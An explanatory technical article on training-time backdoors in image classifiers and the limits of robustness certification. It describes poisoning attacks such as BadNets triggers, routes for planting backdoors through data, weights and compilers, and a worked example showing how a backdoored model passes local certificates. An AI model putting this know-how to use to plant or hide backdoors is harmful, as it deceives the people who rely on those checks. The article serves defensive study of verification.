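# What robustness certification can and cannot guarantee about training-time backdoors

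## How backdoors enter a model and what a certificate claims

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model before it goes into use. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee about how a model behaves when its inputs, or in some versions its training data, change. Researchers developed the best-known certificates for a different threat, in which an attacker makes small changes to the inputs of an honestly trained model. How much these certificates protect against backdoors depends on what each one guarantees.

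### Training as a map

Most work on the subject concerns classifiers, programs that assign one of a fixed list of labels to an input such as a photograph. A modern classifier is usually a neural network: a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. Write D for the training set, a list of examples with their labels. Write s for the random seed, the starting number from which the computer derives the "random" choices of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Write c for the settings, which include the network's architecture, the training code and details such as the step size. The training algorithm A is then a map from these three things to the parameters θ:

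θ = A(D, s, c)

The trained model is a second function, f(θ, x), which takes an input x and returns a label. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a method for certifying models against backdoors, combines the two functions into a single classifier, h(x, D), which depends on both the test input and the training set. An attacker can therefore tamper with x when the model is in use, or with D, perhaps months earlier.

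### Poisoning, triggers and the white square

Poisoning means changing, adding or removing training examples to alter the resulting model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the word more broadly in its taxonomy of attacks, for any interference during training, and calls the narrower act data poisoning. Poisoning does not always create a backdoor, since an attacker may only want to ruin a spam filter's accuracy, which involves no trigger. An attacker can also install a backdoor without changing the training data, by editing the model's weights directly.

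The standard early example comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner that was always dark in the originals, and gave the copies a wrong label. They then added the copies to the training set and retrained a standard network without changing its architecture. They repeated this for all 90 pairs of true digit and false digit. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17% higher than that of a network trained without the altered copies. On images with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

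They then backdoored a detector for American traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

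An ordinary accuracy test cannot catch a backdoor. Gu and colleagues describe a user who sends a network's architecture to an outside trainer, gets parameters back and accepts them if accuracy on a private validation set is high enough. The validation set contains no triggers, so a backdoored network can meet the accuracy target even if the trainer has never seen the set.

Later accounts often draw the trigger as a small white square. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) shows one in the top left corner of a digit, and NIST's glossary uses a square of white pixels as its example. The square makes the attack easy to picture: the model answers 7 whether the square is stamped on a 3 or a 5.

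A trigger is a pattern or change t that turns an input x into a triggered input t(x). For the white square, t overwrites only a few pixels. Papers differ on what else counts as a trigger, and the definition determines what a certificate covers. Pham and Sun consider rectangular stamps of a given size, placed at the same position on every image, and exclude triggers that vary freely from image to image. Weber and colleagues treat the trigger as a pattern added to the input, x + Ω, and limit its magnitude. *BadNets* defines triggers much more broadly, allowing any yes-or-no function on inputs. A photograph restyled to look like sunset could therefore be a trigger, although no stamp produces it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) uses a function of this general kind and confusingly calls it a "backdoor verifier", although it recognises triggers for the attacker and does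 not check models.

The attack success rate of a trigger is the share of inputs that receive the attacker's label y\* once the trigger is added to them. It is rarely 100%, as the stop signs show, and it means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. The 90.3% above was measured on stop signs, and the rate for the same yellow square could be higher or lower on other signs.

### Four ways in

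The formula θ = A(D, s, c) also shows roughly where an attacker can insert a backdoor. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) gives a much more detailed list, with 24 points between the raw data and the running model. For most purposes, these points fall into four groups according to who has to be dishonest.

Training data is the route that requires the least from an attacker. People who publish web pages, contribute to public datasets, or sell or label data each control part of D without access to the developer's machines. NIST warns that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. In the digit experiment, the attack succeeded even when triggered images made up 10% of the training set. Attackers who cannot choose the labels, because someone else labels the data, typically need more poisoned examples.

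Whoever runs the training controls the seed and the settings. People who write software libraries also have some control, since NIST lists the random number generator among the things an attacker with access to source code might modify. The danger is easy to overlook because the training set can be clean, in which case inspecting each example for white squares will find nothing. Clifford and colleagues cite earlier work in which Shumailov and colleagues planted backdoors by tampering with the component that feeds examples to training, so that the data arrived in a harmful order.

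After training, a model is a file of numbers that anyone with write access can edit, including the trainer, the operator of an online model repository and an intruder on either's servers. *BadNets* describes an early case of such editing. It first retrained the final layers of the backdoored American sign detector on clean Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded the detector might do. The backdoor partly survived, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. *BadNets* then multiplied by 20 the input weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger, and repeated the transfer. Accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, while accuracy on clean signs fell less, to 68.3%.

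Compilation and deployment come last. A compiler translates the model into instructions for a particular chip, which a runtime, an operating system and the hardware then execute. The compiler's developers, the firm that ships a precompiled model inside an app, and whoever administers the device all have control at this stage. Clifford and colleagues showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor that exists in neither the data nor the weights. An attacker who doesn't own the compiler could contribute support for a new chip to an open-source project and hide the code that inserts the backdoor in that contribution.

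One party often holds several of these positions. The outside trainer in *BadNets* chooses the seed and the settings, delivers the weights, and can add anything to the training data. A data contributor can only add to the training data, so a strong guarantee against the contributor may provide no protection against the trainer.

### Certificates and verifiers

A certificate is a proof, or a statement with a stated error probability, that a model or a training procedure has a precisely defined property. A verifier is a program that tries to produce a certificate and returns yes, no or unknown. Pham and Sun's verifier, for instance, returns SAFE, UNSAFE or UNKNOWN, and an UNSAFE result includes a working trigger as evidence. A SAFE result is statistical, and in their worked example they set both error rates of the underlying test at 1%.

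A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true property of the kind it handles. Neither property is much use alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "yes" is complete. If a verifier is sound but incomplete, a missing certificate is only weak evidence that the model lacks the property, because the model may have it while the verifier's approximations are too coarse to prove it.

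A sound verifier's guarantee also covers only the specified property. For example, the verifier can correctly certify that no nine-pixel white square activates a model's backdoor when the actual trigger is a sunset tint.

Every certificate fixes some objects and holds for every member of a stated set of others. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a general schema for such properties, which assigns "for every" or "there is" to each object that varies. That object may be an input, a trigger or even the network's own parameters. In this schema, a network has a backdoor if there is a patch such that every input carrying it receives the attacker's label. Certifying that the network has no such backdoor therefore requires showing that, for every patch, at least one input carrying it does not receive that label.

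Under the strict definition, a backdoor trigger must work on every image, so a white square that works on 95% of them doesn't count, even though it would be very useful to an attacker. Pham and Sun avoid this problem by specifying a success rate and certifying that no trigger reaches it.

### Four claims

Almost everything published as a certificate relevant to backdoors is one of four claims or a close variant. In the table, ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between two inputs, r is a radius, T is a family of triggers, q is a success rate, and P is the population from which the inputs come. B(D) is the collection of training sets that differ from D by no more than the poisoning budget, which is the number of examples the certificate allows the attacker to change and the size of the change allowed to each.

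| Claim | In symbols | In words | What stays fixed | What the attacker may control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | For every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r: f(θ, x′) = f(θ, x) | This model gives the same label to every input close to this one | The model θ, the input x, the radius r | Any change to x of size up to r |
| (b) | For every t in T: Pr[f(θ, t(x)) = y\*] < q, with x drawn from P | No trigger in this family works on a share q or more of inputs | The model θ, the family T, the label y\*, the population P | The choice of trigger, within T |
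| (c) | For every D′ in B(D): f(A(D′, s, c), x) = f(A(D, s, c), x) | This input gets the same label from every training set within the budget | The input x, the algorithm A, the seed s, the settings c | The training examples, within the budget |
| (d) | θ = A(D, s, c) | This model came from this data, code and seed | All of it | The contents of D, and the delivery of θ, though substituted parameters make the claim false |

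Claim (a) is local robustness, the property that most published certificates establish. It concerns a finished model with parameters θ, so its truth doesn't depend on how θ was produced. It can hold even if the attacker wrote the whole training set, picked the seed and edited the weights by hand. However, it covers only a single input x and the inputs within radius r of it.

Claim (b) also does not depend on how the model was trained, but it covers a population of inputs instead of a single one. Even an attacker who trained the model and knows every weight cannot find a trigger in T that reaches the success rate q. The claim does not rule out triggers outside T. It also fixes the target label y\*, so a defender who does not know which label the attacker wants has to establish the claim once for each label, as Pham and Sun do for the ten digits.

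Claim (c) is about a training procedure rather than a model. The attacker may alter the data up to the budget. Because x can be any input, the attacker may also put a trigger on it before anyone computes the certificate. The claim holds only if nobody has tampered with the seed, the code or the finished weights. Weber and colleagues state their budget as a bound on the combined size of the patterns in the training images. The square root of the sum of the patterns' squared Euclidean lengths must be less than R.

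In practice, the defender has a training set that may already be poisoned and has never seen the clean one. The certificate still holds if the budget treats differences symmetrically, because a proof that covers every training set within the budget of the received one also covers the clean one, as long as the attacker kept to the budget.

Claim (c) guarantees only that the label stays the same, so the label can still be wrong. If a network trained without poisoned data misreads a digit with a white square on it, the certificate preserves that mistake. The guarantee also depends on which training set is used for comparison. Weber and colleagues compare the poisoned training set with one that has the patterns removed, but their formula keeps the labels that the attacker assigned.

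Claim (d) is an equation between particular objects, with no "for every". It is false if the trainer used another seed, added extra examples or adjusted a weight afterwards. This makes it a natural defence against a dishonest trainer, provided that the trainer did not also choose the data, code and seed on the record. It does not protect against a dishonest data contributor. If D is full of white squares with the label 7, the claim is still true, because the backdoored θ is the actual output of A(D, s, c).

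The certificate also does not extend beyond θ to the machine that runs the model. Clifford and colleagues make this point about proof-of-learning, a scheme by Jia and colleagues in which a trainer proves that it performed the computation needed to train a model. Such a proof would not help detect a compiler's backdoor, which appears only after training. Claims (a) and (b) have the same gap because they concern the mathematical function f(θ, x), and a compiler can give the user a different function.

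## What a local robustness certificate proves

Claim (a), local robustness, holds when a fixed model gives the same label to every input within distance ε (r in the table of claims) of one input x. If a verifier proves the claim, ε is a certified radius for x.

Testing many altered inputs does not prove the claim, because the tests can miss one that changes the label. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example with an image of a handwritten eight and ε = 0.1. They ran a standard attack, which adjusts the image step by step towards a wrong label, for 200 steps with ten random restarts. The network still classified the worst image the attack found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same distance of the original that the network classified as a two.

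### Three distances

The size of ε means little until we know how the certificate measures distance. Treat an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Three measures are common:

- The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- The L∞ ("L-infinity") distance is the largest difference at any single pixel.

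Painting a white square of three by three pixels on the black background of a digit image produces a change with L0 distance 9, L2 distance 3 and L∞ distance 1. Brightening all 784 pixels of the original image by 0.1 instead produces a change with L0 distance 784, L2 distance 2.8 and L∞ distance 0.1. The two changes are almost the same size in L2 but differ by a factor of ten in L∞.

### Interval bound propagation

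The simplest way to prove local robustness is interval bound propagation. The verifier replaces every number in the network with an interval that must contain it, and carries these intervals forward layer by layer. A network with two inputs is enough to show the method:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Let y be the score for label A minus the score for label B, so that the network answers A whenever y is positive. At the input (1, 0.5), y is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. With ε = 0.1 in the L∞ distance, the verifier proceeds as follows:

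1. The first input lies in [0.9, 1.1] and the second in [0.4, 0.6].
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ therefore lies in [1.3, 1.7], and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [0.3, 0.7].
3. Both intervals are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
4. The smallest possible y is 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, and the largest is 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

Since y is positive throughout [0.6, 1.4], the label is A for every input in the region, and the verifier can certify it.

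The bound is correct but loose. Both ReLUs have positive inputs everywhere in this region, so y simplifies to 2x₂, whose true range is [0.8, 1.2]. The bound is wider because the method treats the sum and the difference as independent. To reach 0.6, x₁ would have to be 0.9 in the first term and 1.1 in the second.

The same steps work for a full-sized network. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a vector b, an interval with midpoint μ and half-width r becomes one with midpoint Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The widths can therefore add up but never cancel. At the last layer, the verifier checks whether the lowest possible score of the model's label is above the highest possible score of every other label. According to Gowal and colleagues, this takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

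On an ordinary network, the intervals often become too wide to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues dealt with this by including the interval bounds in the training loss and raising ε slowly from 0. This produced weights for which the simple bounds were tight.

### Linear bounds and branch and bound

If ε in the small example rises to 0.3, interval propagation gives y a range of [−0.2, 2.1]. This range includes negative values, so the verifier returns "unknown", even though the true range is [0.4, 1.6] and the label never changes.

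Linear bound propagation does better because it keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Instead of two numbers per neuron, the verifier stores two linear functions of the inputs, one that is never above the neuron's value and one that is never below it. At ε = 0.1 this gives y = 2x₂ exactly. At ε = 0.3, the difference d = x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.1 to 1.1, so the second ReLU is sometimes zero and sometimes not. Over that interval, ReLU(d) never rises above the straight line between its two end values:

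ReLU(d) ≤ (1.1/1.2)(d + 0.1)

Substituting this into the formula for y gives y ≥ 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ − 0.092 (with rounded coefficients). The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.35. That is positive, so the verifier can now certify label A.

For the upper bound on y, the verifier needs a line that stays below ReLU(d). Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 works, but the slope affects how tight the bound is. Slope 0 gives y ≤ 2.1, while slope 1 gives y ≤ 1.6. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes. It won the latest international competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

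When linear bounds are still too loose, the verifier can divide the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. In the example, it splits on the sign of d. If d is at least zero, then y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. If d is negative, then y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. The lower bound is therefore 0.4, the true minimum. In a larger network, the verifier computes bounds for each case, discards the cases it has proved, and splits the others on another neuron.

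Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if it has unlimited time. Once the verifier has split on every ReLU that could be active or inactive, the network is a linear function within each case, and linear programming can determine whether the label changes there. Because n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, a verifier with a time limit sometimes returns "unknown". Interval propagation and linear bounds alone are sound but incomplete.

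Wurm lists two other families of complete verifier. One translates the network into a logical formula, the other into an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, and both pass the result to a general-purpose solver. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) warn that shortcuts inside such solvers may break soundness. They also show that a correct proof about the network in exact arithmetic may not hold for the running program, which rounds its numbers.

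### Randomized smoothing

All the methods above depend on the network's internal structure. Randomized smoothing needs only its answers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f, the base model, and build a second classifier g from it. To classify x, g considers copies of x with random Gaussian noise added to every coordinate, and returns the label that f is most likely to give them:

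g(x) = the label c with the largest Pr[f(θ, x + η) = c], where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The number σ sets the strength of the noise. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability of the most likely label and pB an upper bound on the probability of every other label, with pA at least as large as pB. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every input whose L2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

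The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, it gives about 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues note that changing one pixel value across its full range of 255 steps, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each, produces an L2 distance of about 1.

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All we know about f is that it gives label A to at least a share pA of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst f consistent with this has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For that f, the share of the moved cloud labelled A is

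Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With the numbers above, a move of length 1 lowers the share from 99% to about 63%, and a move of length 1.16 lowers it to 50%, where A no longer has a majority. The formula cannot be improved without more information about f, because for any move longer than R, some base model fits the same probabilities and makes g change its label.

The certificate covers g, not the base model f. The label f assigns may change at a tiny distance from x, or may differ from g's label at x itself, because any single point has zero probability under the noise and so does not affect g's output. Running g takes much more computation than running f, since it means running f on many noisy copies of every input, but a developer who certifies g and then deploys f to save that computation has no guarantee.

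The certificate also holds only with a stated confidence, because Cohen and colleagues estimate pA and pB by sampling. Nobody can calculate them exactly for a neural network. If f gives the same label to all 688 noisy copies in a sample, we can say with 99.9% confidence that pA is at least 0.99, which gives the radius of 1.16. Even if f gave the same label to all of 100,000 copies, the radius would rise only to about 1.9 at the same confidence.

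The method makes no assumption about f, so f can be a network of any size. It can also be a whole training procedure, with noise added to the training data instead of the input. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses this approach to certify predictions against changed training labels.

### Certified accuracy

To measure a whole model's robustness, researchers run a verifier on every input in a test set. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and the verifier certifies at that radius. The label must be correct because a model that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust, however many inputs it gets wrong.

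Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reported 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii required stronger noise, which also lowered ordinary accuracy, from 67% for the model used at 0.5 to 44% for the model used at 3.0.

Ladner and colleagues give more recent figures for the L∞ distance. The figures cover networks trained to be easy to certify, using CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small colour photographs. The verifier α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A radius of 2/255 lets every colour value change by up to 2 of its 255 steps.

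| Data and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

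Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of inputs that the model classifies both correctly and robustly. The first two rows therefore do not show which network is more robust. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if every image on which the verifier ran out of time were robust and correctly classified, its figure would be 74.61% and the narrow network's would be 72.62%.

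Progress at the larger radius has been slow. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues reported a verified error rate of 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, or a certified accuracy of 32.04%. The best figure in the table is only about three and a half points higher, and the model that achieves it loses a good deal of ordinary accuracy.

When a model is in use, nobody knows the correct label of a new input, and a certificate does not supply it. In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues counted how often verifiers certify mistakes on ten classes of German traffic signs. For one ordinarily trained network and an L∞ radius of about 0.003, roughly 75% of test images were certified and correct, and about 1% were certified and wrong. A certificate is therefore some evidence that the model's label is right on familiar kinds of input, but not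 on unfamiliar ones. Franco and colleagues also prove that ReLU networks are certifiably robust at inputs sufficiently far from the training data, where the label may mean nothing.

### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, the competition that α,β-CROWN won, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on equal-cost hardware. Each task consists of a network, a time limit and a property, often local robustness around one image. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Eleven teams entered in 2026, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

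In the main track of 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on five sets of image networks show how uneven the difficulty is:

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet on TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
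| ResNets on CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign networks with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

These shares are not certified accuracies. For the ResNets and the transformers, the people who set the tasks had removed the images that simple linear bounds could already certify. The 18 VGG-16 tasks range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and they are too few to show reliably how often the network is robust. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to certify. The transformers, tested at a radius of 1/255, are about two thousand times smaller than VGG-16, but they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, and each kind needs its own bounds.

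Comparing the winner with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives some idea of what branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds, without splitting into cases. It produced 544 proofs in the main track, about a quarter of the winner's total, although it also ran without a graphics processor.

A program that implements a sound method can still have bugs. The organisers penalised answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN received one penalty, the second- and third-placed tools none, and the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, 94. Some errors may go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner, but the task-setters had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would be hard to expose. ACT received ten penalties on other tasks. The competition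 does not yet require tools to support a "yes" with a proof that a separate program could check, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal.

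## Why a backdoored model can pass local certification

Even a verifier with no bugs and unlimited time can certify a backdoored model at every input in a test set. Each of those certificates is true, so a better verifier would not help. This can happen even in a model with only two inputs.

### A backdoor in a two-input model

Let each input be a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The first number, x₁, determines the correct label, which is "positive" above 0.5 and "negative" below. The second, x₂, is like the dark corner pixel in the *BadNets* digits and equals 0 in all clean data. An honest model computes the score x₁ − 0.5 and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. A backdoored model computes

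z = (x₁ − 0.5) + 20·ReLU(x₂ − 0.9)

The extra term is zero unless x₂ exceeds 0.9, so the two models give the same score on all clean data.

The clean input (0.2, 0) has a score of −0.3. A change of L∞ size ε can raise x₁ to 0.2 + ε and x₂ to ε. The extra term stays at zero while ε ≤ 0.9, so the label changes only when x₁ passes 0.5, at ε = 0.3. The model without the backdoor has the same radius at this input. At any clean input the radius is |x₁ − 0.5|, which is never more than 0.5, so no certified region reaches the backdoor.

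Even interval bound propagation gives the exact radius here, because the two inputs never interact before the final sum. On any set of clean inputs, the honest and the backdoored model have the same certified accuracy at every radius, and no statistic computed from those certificates can distinguish them.

When x₂ is 1, the extra term becomes 20 × 0.1 = 2 and the score becomes x₁ + 1.5, which is positive for every x₁, so the trigger works on every input. The backdoor produces wrong labels in about 4.4% of the square's area, and that region contains no clean data.

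A verifier can also issue a valid certificate for the wrong label, "positive", at the triggered input (0.2, 1), where the score is 1.7. Lowering both numbers by ε reduces the score by 21ε, so the label stays "positive" until ε reaches 1.7/21, or about 0.08.

Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, changes little. With noise of strength σ = 0.25, only about one noisy copy of (0.2, 0) in 6,000 has x₂ above 0.9. The L2 radius at that input falls from 0.3000 to about 0.2998, and the triggered input again receives a certificate for the wrong label, with a radius of about 0.11.

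### Where the guarantee stops

The trigger moves the point (0.2, 0) by a distance of 1, more than three times the radius certified there, so the certificate does not cover the triggered point.

A verifier could check those points, but someone would have to choose them. Developers usually certify a test set before deployment, which *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) calls offline certification. The percentage of inputs certified predicts robustness in use only if later inputs resemble the test set, and inputs with an attacker's trigger do not. In online certification, the system runs the verifier on each input as it arrives and sends the input to a fallback, such as a human reviewer, if the verifier cannot certify the label. The verifier then checks triggered inputs too, but (0.2, 1) would still pass at any required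 radius below 0.08.

A backdoored model can pass local certification because a certificate shows that a label is constant near an input, whether or not the label is right. *Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this deliberately to protect a model against theft. The model is trained to work only when its input carries a trigger derived from the owner's hardware. On CIFAR-10, one such network was 94.13% accurate with the trigger and 6.02% accurate without it. A thief who has copied the network can search for a substitute trigger that restores its accuracy, and this search defeated the initial design. Yang and colleagues then added randomized smoothing, so that the wrong answers on inputs without the trigger would stay the same within a certified radius. After that, the search reached only 9.25% accuracy, compared with 9.47% without any trigger. The certificates in this scheme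 protect the backdoor, but the owner's trigger has to lie outside the certified radius, because inside it the model would give the same wrong answer with or without the trigger.

Local certification also takes the parameters as given, so its result doesn't depend on how the number 20 got into the two-input model. A guarantee against a backdoor planted through the training data has to cover both changes to the training set and the trigger on the test input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) identifies analysing both changes within one certificate as the main difficulty.

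### Trigger sizes and certified radii

Real triggers often change an input by much more than the radii that researchers certify. The white 3×3 square measured earlier covers 1.1% of a 28×28 digit, yet it changes a black background by 1 in L∞ and 3 in L2. On a colour image, each pixel has three values, so the same square can change the input by up to √27, or about 5.2, in L2.

The table gives the largest possible change for several triggers. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) used the 3×3 and 21×21 patches, and Lorenz and colleagues used the 4×4 patch. The last row is a faint pattern blended into the whole image at 10% weight.

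| Trigger | Largest L∞ change | Largest L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| One greyscale pixel | 1 | 1 |
| 3×3 patch on a digit | 1 | 3 |
| 4×4 patch on a digit | 1 | 4 |
| 3×3 patch on a colour photograph | 1 | 5.2 |
| 21×21 patch on a colour photograph | 1 | 36.4 |
| Whole 28×28 digit blended with a pattern at 10% | 0.1 | 2.8 |

Common L∞ radii range from about 0.1 to 0.4 for digits and from 1/255 to 8/255 for colour photographs. A black-to-white patch changes pixel values by 2.5 times the largest digit radius and about 32 times the largest photograph radius.

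Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) give reference values for certified L2 radii in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* They trained networks on noisy copies of clean images, smoothed the networks, and averaged the certified radii over 500 test images of one class, counting misclassified images as zero. The average was between 0.90 and 1.55 for the digit 8, depending on the noise, and between 0.52 and 0.63 for ships in CIFAR-10.

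These comparisons use the largest change a patch can make. A nine-pixel white patch on a mid-grey background changes each pixel by only 0.5, which gives an L2 size of 1.5. The same trigger may therefore fall within the certified radius on some images.

Better verifiers cannot extend L∞ certification to cover every trigger. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a region of L∞ radius 1 contains every possible image, so a model certified at that radius for even one image would have to give all images the same label. Two images with different labels cannot both have a certified radius even slightly above 0.5, because the image halfway between them would lie in both regions and need both labels.

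The gap is smaller for L2 on digits. When Mehra and colleagues attacked their smoothed classifiers, the predicted label changed at an average L2 distance of 3.3 to 4.0 for the digit 8 and 1.8 to 2.0 for ships, so the true radii cannot be larger on average. For those models, a perfect verifier might certify a radius just large enough to cover a 3×3 patch on an average digit, but the radius would be far too small to cover a full-contrast patch on a colour photograph.

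### What a local certificate excludes

If an input x has certified radius r, a trigger that changes x by less than r cannot change the label the model gives x, however the attacker planted the trigger.

The guarantee also covers triggers that vary from one image to the next, most of which Pham and Sun exclude from their method. They point out that the small changes an attacker makes to individual inputs are a restricted kind of input-specific trigger, so ruling out all input-specific triggers would be at least as hard as proving local robustness. So within its radius, a local certificate covers more kinds of trigger than a certificate about stamps.

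Because of this guarantee, certified accuracy limits how much a small trigger can do across a test set. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 verification competition had a certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255. The network labels that share of the 10,000 test images correctly, and a trigger that changes no colour value by more than 2/255 cannot change those labels. With such a trigger, the network can therefore mislabel at most 33.96% of the images, including those it already gets wrong without one.

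The blended pattern in the table, a more realistic example, changes no pixel by more than 0.1, so it cannot change the label of a digit certified at an L∞ radius of 0.3. A person looking through the images might easily miss this faint pattern, but the white square, which the certificate does not cover, is easy to see.

What a certificate guarantees also depends on how it measures distance. An L0 certificate with a radius of nine, which allows arbitrary changes to any nine pixels, would guarantee that no 3×3 patch could change the prediction at that input, whatever the patch's brightness or position. No L∞ certificate can guarantee this for a model that predicts more than one label. Even the L0 certificate would hold only for the inputs on which it was computed.

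### Certified training and backdoor success

A certificate on clean inputs does not rule out a backdoor, but training a model to be certifiable may still make backdoors more or less likely to work. The main experiments on this effect date from 2020 to 2022 and use networks that are small by current standards.

Weng and colleagues poisoned the training data with a clean-label attack, in which the altered images keep their correct labels. They added a small patch to the bottom right corner of some training images from a chosen target class. They then trained one network normally and another with interval bound propagation, the certified training method of Gowal and colleagues, using a training radius of ε = 0.4 for MNIST. Finally, they added the patch to test images and counted how often each network wrongly predicted the target class.

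| Data | Share of training images poisoned | Training | Accuracy | Certified | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5% | Ordinary | 99.4% | – | 36.3% |
| MNIST | 5% | Certified | 97.5% | 84.1% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | Ordinary | 87.9% | – | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | Certified | 47.7% | 24.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | Ordinary | 88.7% | – | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | Certified | 50.8% | 25.8% | 100% |

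The second row shows the same effect as the two-input example, but on real data. The network had certificates for 84.1% of its inputs, yet the trigger succeeded 92.4% of the time.

Weng and colleagues found the same pattern with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it but produces no certificate. The backdoor's success rate rose from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST, from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet. Even a one-pixel trigger succeeded 57% of the time on the adversarially trained MNIST network, compared with 12.2% on the ordinary one.

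Their explanation is that robust training discourages a network from relying on faint cues, which a small change can erase, and leaves it more dependent on strong ones. A trigger is a strong cue that always comes with the target label. This is plausible for ε = 0.4, because a change of that size can raise a black pixel only to 0.4 and lower a white one only to 0.6, so a black-and-white pattern stays readable.

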